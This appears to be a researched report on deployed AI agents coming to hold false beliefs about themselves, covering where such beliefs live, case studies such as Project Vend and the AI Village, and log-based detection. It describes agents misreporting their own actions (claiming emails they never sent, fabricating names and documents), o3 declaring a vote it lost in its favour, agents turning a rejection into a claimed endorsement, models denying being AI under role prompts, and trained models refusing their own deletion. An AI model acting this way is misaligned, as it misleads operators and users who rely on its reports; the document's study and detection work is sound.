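# What to do when a deployed AI agent comes to hold false beliefs about itself during a task

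## What an agent knows about itself and where that knowledge is kept

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out through a tool such as a browser or an email account, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies and research groups now leave agents working this way for hours or weeks. During these long runs, an agent sometimes starts to write and act as though something false were true of itself, such as that it has a body or that it sent a message it never sent. Its operators' main options are to clear its memory, restore an earlier saved state, send it a correction, or pass the problem to a person. Whether any of these helps depends a good deal on where the false belief is stored.

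### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The software assembles one long text, the prompt, out of standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the environment (the current folder, for instance) and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool.
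3. If the model asked for a tool, the software runs it and adds both the request and the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The model reads the lengthened prompt and chooses again. The cycle stops when it produces an answer with no tool request in it.

The model itself is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing between steps and has access only to its current input (Perrier and Bennett, 2026, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*). An agent can refer to what it did ten minutes ago because that input includes a record of it, part of which the model wrote earlier.

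The context window is the text the model can read at one time when it chooses its next action, and it has a maximum length. Near the limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarises its older history, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost when this happens. Anything that has to outlast the context window must be kept in persistent memory, meaning notes, summaries or databases that the agent reads back later.

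The AI Village, a public experiment run by the charity AI Digest, is a good example because its staff have described in detail how it works. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that it has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and email account, the agents share a group chat, and staff usually set a new goal each week. The project began with four agents working two hours a day. In the essay *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer, counts 27 agents working eight hours a day.

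A Village agent's prompt has three parts. The first is text the staff wrote about the agent's situation, its tools and the current goal. The second is the agent's memory, which it wrote itself. The third is recent events: chat messages, the agent's latest actions and the reasoning that went with them. The model picks one action, the server executes it and takes a screenshot, and the model receives a new prompt. After about 40 actions, the software has the agent consolidate, which means writing down whatever it chooses to keep. That note is added to the end of the memory file, and a new session begins with a prompt that includes the note but not the 40 actions.

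When an agent's memory file exceeds the maximum length, the agent has to rewrite it to be shorter. Staff called this uncommon in a message of 25 May 2026, included in AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026). The same day, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut its file to about 4,000 characters, but the minimum was 7,500. A fact from an agent's first month may therefore reach it in a note that has been rewritten more than once. Shoshannah Tekofsky, a member of the Village's staff, compares the agents' reliance on notes to amnesia in Thing of Things' interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, because at every call the model starts from its notes and tries to work out what happened.

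### Five places for a belief

An agent's weights are the numbers set by training, and they don't change during a task. They already contain a good deal about what "I" means. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model first learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Most of those characters are human, which could explain why models sometimes talk about themselves as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and OpenAI's o3 has described running code on its own MacBook Pro. The persona explanation is a theory, and its proponents say they are unsure how complete it is.

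Training text can also give a model false beliefs about who made it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) traces this confusion to general datasets full of references to popular services. In *STEMMA* (2026), most models that named the wrong maker when pressed about their identity named a company like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The best evidence that self-descriptions in the weights affect choices comes from Hao and Ho's *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (2026). They trained five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of several answers to what "I" refers to, such as the weight file, the running process or the model family. They filtered out anything that stated or implied a preference or an intention. They then asked the models to approve permanent endings, such as deleting the weights or terminating the running process. Models that had learned to identify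 with their weights refused to approve deleting them 45 percentage points more often than the untrained versions, and models that had learned to identify with the running process refused its termination 52 points more often. Each test was a single message with a menu of options, so we can infer little about how such a self-description would hold up over a week of work.

The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which the software sends with every request. It can be wrong or incomplete. Binksmith mentions staff stepping in when agents were confused for a good reason, such as when the staff had forgotten to explain part of the set-up. Operators also can't count on an agent to recognise a false statement in its instructions. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) gave agents a false written statement about the colour of their own simulated bodies and a mirror to check it with.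 Some agents believed the mirror over the statement, but this ability was limited and varied a lot between models.

The context window holds a record of what has happened recently, including claims about the agent made by other people and by the agent itself. If the agent writes "I have emailed the supplier", that sentence becomes part of its input at the next step, whether or not it sent the email.

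Persistent memory holds whatever the agent thought worth keeping. AI Digest has published the reasoning of one Village agent as it prepared an end-of-day memory entry. The agent wanted to remember that it was a "temporary guest", that it had no Google or GitHub account, that an administrator would set up accounts over the weekend, and that it had a draft file it had not yet committed. These may all have been accurate that evening. But if the administrator did as promised, the note that it had no accounts was false by Monday, and it would have appeared in every prompt until the agent revised it.

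The last place is the records of outside systems: sent-mail folders, code repositories, account balances, and the action log, a list of tool calls and results that the surrounding software, not the model, writes. These records are usually the best place to find out what an agent did, but they don't affect the agent until something brings them into the prompt. Kozobarich found that Village agents wrote exhaustive records and seldom went back to them. When they use the agents' search tool for the Village's history, a second AI reads the transcript and writes an answer, so they don't see the raw record.

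Perrier and Bennett give this gap between stored and active information a precise form. Suppose an agent's identity has two ingredients, p (its role) and q (a limit on what it may do), and write ◇p for "p is active at some step in this stretch of the run", where active means present in a way that can affect the next output. Then

◇(p ∧ q) ⇒ ◇p ∧ ◇q

but the converse fails. The role might be active at one step and the limit at the next, with no step at which both are. Someone who asks the agent about each in turn will get two correct answers, and yet the agent may never have made a decision with both in view. That much is logic. How often it happens in a given agent is an empirical matter, and Perrier and Bennett propose measuring it by counting the stretches in which every ingredient turns up somewhere and the stretches in which all of them turn up together.

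### What counts as a belief about itself

"Belief" is shorthand here. An agent's self-model is what its outputs treat as true of itself, where outputs include tool calls as well as sentences. Nothing in this definition requires inner experience. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, draw the line in the same place: whether a model is sentient has no empirical answer, they write, but one can test whether it functionally believes that it is, by comparing its answers with classifiers trained on its internal activations. (The models they tested denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful.)

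Tool calls belong in the definition because what a model says about itself is a poor guide to what it does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, and the predictions correlated with the measured behaviour at only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models seem to answer mostly from a general theory of AI assistants. A model can also have information and fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this in simple text-based grid worlds in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. In the mirror experiment, agents that named their own colour correctly did not always move accordingly. A self-model can therefore be inconsistent, since an agent may describe itself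 correctly and still act as if something else were true.

Its contents fall into five kinds, and an agent can be wrong about any of them:

- Identity and body: a shopkeeping agent at Anthropic announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.
- Abilities and tools: now and then, Binksmith reports, a Village agent stops remembering that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.
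- Role and authority: Village agents planning an experiment on human subjects assumed that they had researchers and an ethics board, Tekofsky told Thing of Things.
- Past actions: Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied having posted a message in the Village chat even after another agent produced the timestamped logs, in Kozobarich's account.
- Current status: Gemini 2.5 Pro declared itself "completely blocked" by an attack on its file system, which was almost certainly an ordinary disk problem according to a summary that AI Digest published (Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it, and it carries a warning about possible errors).

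These anecdotes show that each kind of error happens, but not how often. Some involve models that are now old, and Tekofsky said newer ones were getting better at recognising that they have no bodies.

### Role-play, lies, factual errors and confabulation

An agent may say false things about itself because someone asked it to. In one Village game, each agent secretly rolled a die every morning, and whoever rolled a one had to sneak a reference to an egg into the shared code without getting caught. A saboteur who posed as an honest contributor was following the rules. Whether an agent's current instructions call for the role is a more workable test of role-play than whether the agent is simulating a character, since on Marks and colleagues' account the ordinary Assistant is a character too. An agent that kept hiding egg references after the game had ended would have a false self-model.

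*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines a lie as requiring that the model know the true answer and have an incentive, explicit or implied, to give a false one. These conditions are easy to set up in a laboratory but harder to judge in a long-running agent. The best illustration is probably o3. When Tekofsky asked it in a test to open a Twitter account, it couldn't, and it reported an invented handle and password instead. She looked back through other data and found that o3 would repeatedly make up placeholder data, lose track of having done so, and then reason about the data as though it were real. Making up the data looks something like lying, but by the end the agent has a false belief about what it did. As Tekofsky told Thing of Things, "it fooled itself". Staff had the same trouble classifying a batch of emails that agents wrote to charities. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, on the AI Village Blog,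 reports that the majority contained "factual errors, hallucinations, or possibly lies, depending on what you think counts".

Ordinary factual errors concern the world. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) classes such errors by agents on long tasks as false assumptions, for example relying on a software interface that does not exist. Some errors concern both the world and the agent itself. During a chess tournament, Gemini 3 noticed that its clicks were slow to register, concluded that a tired human was pressing the buttons on its behalf, and used a tool to summon a real person. It was wrong about its environment and about how its own actions worked.

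Many of these cases involve confabulation, a term from neuropsychology. Here it means that an agent fills a gap with a made-up account and presents it as fact, with no sign of intent to deceive. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with a memory impairment who has been married for 30 years but says it has been four months. Asked how he can then have four children, he falsely replies that they are adopted. The wrong date is a primary confabulation, and the adoption story he uses to defend it is a secondary one. Such patients are sincere and show "great resistance to being confronted with the truth", according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*. An operator who challenges an agent's account has reason to watch for secondary confabulations too. The resemblance is in the output, however. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without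 Success* (2026) attributes it to a model's tendency to produce plausible explanations without access to the causes they describe, which implies nothing about sincerity.

Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts an error as confabulation only if nothing short of retraining can fix it, so an error that a reminder can fix would not qualify. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studies "memory confabulation", in which an agent stores a false account, reads it back on later attempts and acts on it. In *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), a reasoning model invented a past for itself in 36% of its replies when users shared a personal experience and asked for a response in kind. An instruction could remove the behaviour. These were conversations designed to provoke it, so the figure shouldn't carry over to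 agents at work.

An agent can also hold a false self-model without confabulating. For example, the Village guest's note about its missing accounts was wrong only because it had gone out of date.

### What each response can reach

A memory reset removes some or all of the context window or persistent memory before the agent continues. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a new session in Claude Code starts with a fresh context window but keeps saved notes and instruction files, so a false belief in the notes would carry over. A rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and discards what came after. Claude Code copies files before it edits them, so a rollback can restore those too, but it can't recall an email the agent has sent.

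A correction message is text from a person, a program or another agent telling the agent that a belief is wrong. It normally adds to the context and deletes nothing. Bolin notes that Codex handles changed settings the same way, by appending a new message and leaving the earlier one in place. Escalation passes a decision, or control of the task, to a person. It does not by itself correct the information stored in any of these places, but it can delay an action while the person decides what to do.

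None of the four changes the weights. If a model's training inclines it to write as a human would, that inclination will remain unless someone replaces the model.

| Response | Trained weights | System prompt | Context window | Persistent memory | Outside records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory reset | Untouched | Untouched | Loses some or all of its text | Changes only if the reset covers it | Untouched |
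| Rollback | Untouched | Untouched, unless the checkpoint holds an older version | Goes back to its earlier text | Goes back only if the checkpoint includes it | Files with saved copies can go back; sent messages and payments stand |
| Correction message | Untouched | Untouched | Gains a message; the false text stays | Untouched until the agent writes a new note | Untouched |
| Escalation | Untouched | Untouched until the person edits it | Gains the person's reply, if there is one | Untouched until the person edits it | Untouched until the person makes repairs |

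## How a false belief about itself forms and lasts

Project Vend, the experiment behind the blue blazer, is probably the best-documented case of a working agent starting to claim it was human. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. It also kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

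Claudius's instructions described it partly as a person and partly as software. The system prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, began by calling it the owner of a vending machine. A longer copy in the blog post *Claude's Vending Machine Identity Crisis Claude Opus 4* (2025) gives it a name, an email address and a "home office" at a street address. But it also includes the sentence "You are a digital agent" and mentions that humans at Andon Labs could do physical jobs such as restocking, so Claudius had correct information about what it was throughout.

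### From an invented colleague to a blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". During the exchanges that night, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. According to Anthropic, it then seemed to snap into role-playing as a real human.

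The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, though its email tool couldn't send real email. Eventually it noticed that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security, at which it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. The meeting never happened, and nobody had played such a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to baffled employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

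Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. Parts of the set-up were deceptive, and Claudius had discovered some of them. For example, its instructions described its conversations as email when they were on Slack. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler without making this clear to the agent. An agent that finds one false statement in its instructions has some reason to doubt the others, including the one about being a digital agent, but Anthropic doesn't say the deception caused the episode. Anthropic employees may also have influenced Claudius, since they had been trying to make it misbehave from the start.

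The order of events suggests that each invention made the next one easier. The false belief about Sarah concerned a past conversation. The contract signing was also in the past, but it required Claudius to have a body, and believing that may have made it easier for Claudius to believe it could wear a tie and deliver snacks. This resembles the secondary confabulation of Henry, who explained his four children by saying they were adopted. This is only one reading of a summary by the company that ran the experiment, and the summary covers a single episode in a model that is now old.

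It is hard to learn from Claudius's recovery how to fix such an agent. Claudius ended up with a correct view of what it was, but it gave a false explanation of how it had come to think otherwise. The employees' objections and the change of date both came before the recovery, and Claudius mentioned only the date when it explained the episode afterwards. Operators can't count on a date that happens to give an agent an excuse to drop its false belief.

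### Summaries that leave out the doubt

Claudius recorded its invented meeting in its notes, where a false belief can outlast the conversation that produced it. AI Village agents also rely on notes, and Kozobarich observed that these tend to preserve an agent's conclusions but not its uncertainty or reasoning.

Suppose an agent clicks "send" on an email to a supplier and the page freezes. It reasons that the email probably went but that it should check the sent-mail folder. At the end of the session it writes "emailed the supplier". Some days later it has to shorten its memory file and changes the line to "supplier contacted, awaiting reply". The agent now tells its operator that the supplier is slow to respond. Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but the agent dropped the word "probably" at the first step, and nothing in the later versions would prompt it to check whether the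 email was sent.

Kozobarich reports that agents often catch mistakes of this kind within a session because they can compare what they see with their action logs. After several summaries, however, only the conclusion remains. Some of the surviving lines are assurances such as "I verified before reporting", which give the agent a reason not to check again in the next session. Where the notes have a gap, an agent may invent a plausible explanation and treat it as true.

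A correction can get lost the same way. During the game with the hidden egg references, the agent Claude Code had a technical failure, and the other agents voted it out as a suspected saboteur. The next day an administrator explained that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one later wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". This false belief was about another agent, but an agent's notes about its own past go through the same process.

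DeepSeek-V3.2, another Village agent, wrote, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." This describes the problem well, but it is weak evidence because models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. Kozobarich's observations, which come from following the Village over a long period, are stronger evidence, though she is clear that they aren't a controlled experiment. They show that summaries lose doubts, but not what share of false self-beliefs begins that way.

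### Placeholders that become facts

A placeholder is a made-up value that stands in for a real one until somebody replaces it. It's harmless as long as the agent remembers that it's made up. OpenAI's o3 often forgot, as it did with the Twitter account it invented. AI Village staff suspected that o3 lost the reminder that something was fake when it compressed its memory. According to the AI Village Blog, they compared o3 with the Village's other models and found that none of the others had this habit.

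o3's unusually realistic placeholders made the problem worse. When staff asked agents with fresh memories to create a personal website, o3 invented a person, Alex Doe, for the site to be about. A month later, a believable name and life story are harder to recognise as fake than a username like "test123".

Lost labels could explain some of o3's claims about its own situation, such as that it had a phone and could ring venues for an event the agents were planning, or that it owned a survey account that was actually Claude Opus 4's. But when the agents voted on whether o3 should stay on as leader, o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking, though nine of the 13 votes had gone against it. The blog post notes that o3 also tended to assume it was in charge, and this tendency seems to explain the announcement better than a forgotten placeholder does.

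The label can disappear without any summarising. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a vending agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. An employee asked who on the agent's team ensured fair prices, and the agent described a nonexistent pricing and finance team with four roles. When the employee asked for names, the agent reasoned that it had none, that it could offer "internal placeholder names", and that it shouldn't fabricate real ones. It then replied that the team consisted of Alex Martinez, Priya Patel, Maria Chen and Luis Gomez.

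In another case, the same model looked for a safety inspection report that didn't exist. It reasoned that it couldn't send email but could say that it had. It then gave the employee a made-up summary and wrote that it had emailed him the full document. This is closer to a lie than to a false belief, since the reasoning contained the truth. But the reply stays in the conversation, so if the software drops the reasoning from later prompts, the agent will read that it sent the document and find no trace of having known otherwise.

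Questioning an agent about a false claim can also lead it to invent more details. A GPT-5 agent at Andon Labs falsely claimed to have a script that filled an Amazon shopping cart and stopped before the final click. As an employee kept asking, the agent described how the script logged in, then gave the script's name, then listed its inputs and outputs. Each answer became part of the text the agent would read before its next one, so a question meant to expose the story also gave the agent more false details to stay consistent with.

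Andon Labs treats these cases as deception and thinks the agents made things up to please customers. It also says that most of its agents' false statements look unintentional, and the agents usually apologise and correct themselves when someone points out the mistake. So the stubborn cases are probably a minority, at least among the errors that people notice.

### Agreement that looks like evidence

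When agents work in a group, an agent can mistake other agents' repetition of its error for confirmation. During a project on global poverty, Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool to help people find out which benefits they qualified for, and the Village's Claude agents emailed charities about it. Heifer International wrote separately to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reject the tool. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" their work.

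Over dozens of emails, the agents' claims of success grew to include that Heifer had found the tool valuable, had tested its loading speed (o3 had done that), and was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection letter. Its memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim, but its emails repeated the claim. The AI Village Blog found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. Still, an endorsement is useful for promotion, and that may have sustained the claim as much as the agreement among the agents did.

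Agreement is good evidence only if the people or agents who agree have checked separately. If five agents read the same mistaken chat message and all accept it, they still have only one source. Kozobarich describes an experiment from the paper *Agents of Chaos* in which two agents assessed a suspicious request using the same identity signal, which an attacker might have compromised. They treated their agreement as a second check. They correctly rejected the request, but their method would have failed if the signal had been compromised.

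She also describes a more controlled study of what its researchers call the Mandela effect. Agents took part in group discussions where other agents presented persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts, and the agents later adopted the false claims as memories. Those facts weren't about the agents themselves, but if an agent has no record of its own actions in its context window, it's in much the same position with them as with any other fact.

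Sometimes one confident agent is enough to spread a false belief. When Sonnet 4.5 denied having posted its confession in the egg game, other agents began to doubt the timestamped logs, and some couldn't find the message. Claude Opus 4.5, which had first spotted the confession, apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

### The messages that Claude Opus 4.5 did not recognise

In August 2026 Opus 4.5 made a mistake about its own messages, and this time it convinced the others. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* is an account by one outside observer, floomf2653, who had been following the Village for several days and reconstructed the events from its public recordings. The times are approximate.

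Each Village agent had its own job at the time. Claude Opus 4.6 traded on Manifold Markets, a prediction market with a currency called mana, and had a loan to repay by 7 August. Opus 4.5 ran a newsletter and was messaging Manifold users about the loan. GLM-5.2 looked after the other agents' well-being.

1. At about 1:55 pm on 6 August, Opus 4.5 asked three users to send money to help Opus 4.6. Immediately afterwards, someone broke into Opus 4.6's account and sent most of its mana away. Opus 4.5 told the users not to pay after all.
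2. At about 2:24 pm, one of the users asked for Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to the lender. Opus 4.5 passed this request on to the agents' chat and to another user, aydi. Opus 4.6 refused. Opus 4.5 then forwarded Opus 4.6's reply to the other two users but forgot aydi, so its conversation with aydi ended with the request to pay.
3. From 3:16 pm, GLM-5.2 warned the agents that the requests for repayment were examples of "Pattern 14", a type of manipulation that it was keeping count of. It soon described them as a coordinated campaign by three parties. At 3:57 pm Opus 4.6 edited its memory, replacing an instruction to ignore spam with one to ignore all pressure over the loan.
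4. At 9:42 the next morning, Opus 4.5 read an offer from aydi to help cover the debt. It classed the offer as another Pattern 14 attempt. Looking back through the conversation, it found its own message about paying the lender, reasoned that it didn't remember sending it, and wondered whether someone had hacked it.

The agents then treated this as a real impersonation. Three of them listed it in a draft post as instance 66 of Pattern 14. The observer thought GLM-5.2 never considered that Opus 4.5 might be mistaken, because the pattern had led it to expect an impersonation.

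The case is useful because the outside record was correct and Opus 4.5 had read it. A message in its own account contradicted its memory, in which the agents were standing firm against demands for money, and it concluded that the message must be fake. The action log from the previous afternoon would have settled whether it was. The observer blames the story the agents had settled on the day before, which fits the timing well. But an intruder really had broken into another agent's account less than a day earlier, so Opus 4.5 might have suspected a hack without GLM-5.2's help, and no one reran the day without Pattern 14 to find out.

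The opposite mistake also occurs, though the evidence for it is weaker. Grande AI Hub Digest's *Developers Catch Claude Attributing Its Own Commands to Users* (2026) collects complaints from April 2026 that Claude wrote instructions and then insisted they had come from the user. One developer reported that Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval. The digest is a second-hand summary, and the developer whose blog post publicized the problem at first suspected that the surrounding software was mislabelling the text. If so, the model correctly read a false record. A model has to infer who wrote each passage from labels and context, and either can mislead it.

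### Why an agent might claim to be human

Missing information can explain why an agent forgets sending a message. It is harder to explain why an agent would claim to have a body, particularly when the system prompt rules it out. One explanation is the persona theory of Marks and colleagues, in which the Assistant draws on human characters from the training text. They cite an agent's claim to be wearing a blazer as an example.

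Research on models' internal activations gives the theory some support. In work that Anthropic describes, researchers prompted models to adopt many different personas and recorded their activations. The direction along which the personas varied most tracked how much a persona resembled an AI assistant. The researchers call this direction the Assistant Axis, and define it as the average activations for the Assistant minus the average for the other personas. According to Marks and colleagues, pushing a model far away from the Assistant end of the axis can make it seem to forget that it's an AI assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, move a model in that direction without any such intervention. The axis is also present before the training that turns a model into an assistant, which fits the theory.

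So an odd conversation could plausibly lead a model to adopt a human character. We don't know whether Claudius came to adopt one this way, because Anthropic's account gives no measurements of its activations. The theory also explains why a human character is available better than it explains why one appeared on 31 March rather than another day.

A related explanation is that the agent starts out playing a role and the role takes over. There's plenty of evidence that roles change what models say about themselves. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked 16 open-weight models about their knowledge and expertise. With neutral instructions, they acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of responses, but with a professional role to play, they did so in 36.2%. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, used questions that real people had written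 to find out whether they were talking to a machine. Its researchers took the models that disclosed most often and varied the instructions:

| Instructions | Replies that disclosed being an AI |
|---|---|
| No role | 75–91% |
| A role, such as a customer service agent | 52–78% |
| A role, plus "Never say you are AI" | 3–27% |

The figures cover text and speech models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from close to 90% with no role to below 5% with the last instruction. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers told three models to keep up a human persona and asked them five questions such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None admitted to being an AI.

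But a model that follows an instruction to pass as human doesn't necessarily believe it is human. In the study of professional personas, adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%. In many of the cases where the models hadn't disclosed that they were AI, they evidently still had that information. Also, *RealityTest* counts an evasive answer as a failure to disclose, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model claimed to be human.

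Claudius had no instruction to pass as human, so if a role took over, it must have grown out of the shopkeeper's job and the agent's own earlier statements. In *RealityTest*, disclosure had risen in some scenarios and fallen in others after 20 turns, with no overall trend. That's some evidence against a general drift towards claiming to be human as conversations get longer, but 20 turns is very short compared with weeks of shopkeeping.

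Training a model to deny having human-like states can lead it to claim to be human, according to the forum essay *Should AIs have a right to their ancestral humanity?*, whose writer spent a year on a Discord server where people and AI models chat together. Suppose a model has firmly learned that an AI can't find anything funny. If a conversation then leads it to write as though it were amused, it can resolve the contradiction by concluding that it isn't an AI.

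The writer had seen two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, claim to be human on the server and resist correction. Sonnet 3.7 joined one conversation by announcing that it had a secret, which was that it was a human pretending to be Claude. When the writer reran the conversation from that announcement, Sonnet 3.7 gave the same secret in several of the new versions, so the claim wasn't one unlucky sample. In another channel, o3 claimed to be an AI safety researcher called Owen.

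Sonnet 3.7 and o3 had both claimed to be human. To look for something else they had in common, the writer asked nearly a dozen models to rate, from 1 to 10, how connected they felt to a "phantom body" within their weights. These two were among the firmest in denying any sense of a body. Sonnet 3.7 regularly answered 0, which was below the scale, and o3 mostly answered below 5, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 3.5 usually answered between 6 and 8.

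The pattern is intriguing, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from two models and a leading question, and the models differed in many ways besides how firmly they denied having a body. The conversations were also unusual, and a user who had been badgering another model in the chat commented under the essay that this had probably made Sonnet 3.7 more adamant. A proper test would take two copies of the same model, train only one to deny human-like states, and run both in the same job for weeks.

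Marks and colleagues have a related concern that a model trained to deny having emotions or moral status might infer that the Assistant is hiding something. Their prediction is about concealment and resentment, and it doesn't imply that the model would claim to be human. The obvious remedy is to tell the model that it isn't human, and the essay reports that o3's system prompt came to include the line "You are NOT human and do NOT have a physical form." If the essay is right, this might strengthen the denial that causes the trouble. It might also help, but the essay has no before-and-after comparison, so we can't tell which happened.

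The human-text and role-play explanations fit together fairly easily, with training supplying the human characters and a conversation bringing one of them out. They also have better evidence than the third explanation. None of the three would let an operator predict which agent will be affected or when.

### Models released in 2026

AI agents probably claim to be human less often than they used to, but nobody seems to have published a count by year. The clearest spontaneous cases involve Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, which both came out in the first half of 2025. The closest thing to a rerun of Project Vend with a 2026 model is Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop that Andon Labs opened in April 2026. Sherwood News interviewed the shop's manager, an agent called Luna, about its job in *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*. Ryan reports in RetailWire that Luna was created with Claude Sonnet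 4.6 and has a corporate card, a phone number and access to the shop's security cameras.

Luna has had more opportunity than Claudius to imagine itself as a person, since it deals with human employees, suppliers and a real lease. Yet *On Running a Real Business*, a page written in Luna's voice, lists "A body" among the things Luna doesn't have and says it can't stock shelves or move furniture. The comparison is loose because much more than the model has changed. Anthropic and Andon Labs had already adjusted the set-up for Project Vend's second phase, and Luna is publicly labelled an AI shopkeeper.

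The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI. Luna wasn't honest with those applicants, but this isn't a sign that it believed it was human.

*RealityTest* doesn't show steady improvement either. In its main comparison, which gave every model a role to play, GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI in 13% of replies and the newer GPT-5.1 did so in 86%. Among Claude models, however, the figure rose from 52% for Sonnet 4 to 92% for Haiku 4.5, then fell to 66% for Opus 4.6, the most recent of them. The benchmark measures only answers to a direct question, so it would miss a false claim that an agent made unprompted, such as that it was putting on a tie.

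There's less sign of progress on false beliefs about past actions. In August 2026, more than a year after Claudius invented a person named Sarah, Opus 4.5 denied writing messages it had sent. GLM-5.2, the agent responsible for the others' well-being, believed it.

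## Detecting the error while the task is running

The action log would have shown that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the messages it blamed on a hacker. Software can continuously compare an agent's claims with its log during a task, without access to the model's internals. But this only helps with claims that can be checked against a record. To catch broader changes in how an agent presents itself, researchers have tried reading the model's internal activity, which is more interesting scientifically but so far much less useful to someone running an agent.

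### Checking claims against records

An operator usually has at least three records to check an agent's claims against:

| Claim | Record | Sign of an error | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I emailed the supplier" | Action log | No call to the email tool, or a call that failed | Whether the supplier read it |
| "I'll ring the venue" | The list of tools the software gives the model | No phone tool | Whether a listed tool works |
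| "I approve refunds here" | The permission table, which sets out what each account may do | The agent's account can't approve refunds | Whether a manager agreed to it in conversation |

The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log of its actions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one way to ensure this. Wrapper programs sit between the agent and its tools and copy every request, a trap in the command line records each command before it runs, and a background process watches for changes to files. The agent can't tell a wrapper from the real tool, and it can't write to the folder that holds the log. If the agent reports a step that has no log entry, it may have invented the step.

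Failures belong in the log too. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) counts tool errors, empty results, retries and access refusals as events. Without them, a log might show that the agent called its email tool but not that the call failed, which would seem to confirm that it had emailed the supplier.

An agent's role is hard to check because the agent can change how it describes itself. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) attaches the audit record to a fixed core identity and lets the agent's tone and self-description change freely. An agent that started signing its messages "Head of Purchasing" would still act under its core identity, and software could block a purchase that this identity isn't authorized to make. But the design doesn't treat the new signature as a fault, so detecting it requires a separate check.

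A workable procedure might go like this:

1. Pick out what the agent claims about itself, both in its messages and in any note it is about to save. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, suggests watching for phrases like "as we determined earlier" when no earlier step determined anything.
2. Find a record that could settle the claim. If there isn't one, mark the claim as unchecked.
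3. Compare them. For an action, check that the call exists, then that the tool, the inputs and the result all match what the agent claims.
4. Look for an innocent explanation of any mismatch, such as an instruction to play a role or an action the agent hasn't got to yet.
5. If there is none, hold any action that depends on the claim.

These steps combine advice from several papers, none of which tested the whole procedure.

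*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* gives an example of a true alarm, in which an agent reported that it had searched the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. A check only for whether a search took place would have missed the error, and the agent probably wouldn't have caught it either. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined calls that were valid in form but contained a wrong value. When such a call went through, agents failed two thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have solved, and they rarely repeated the call with the right value.

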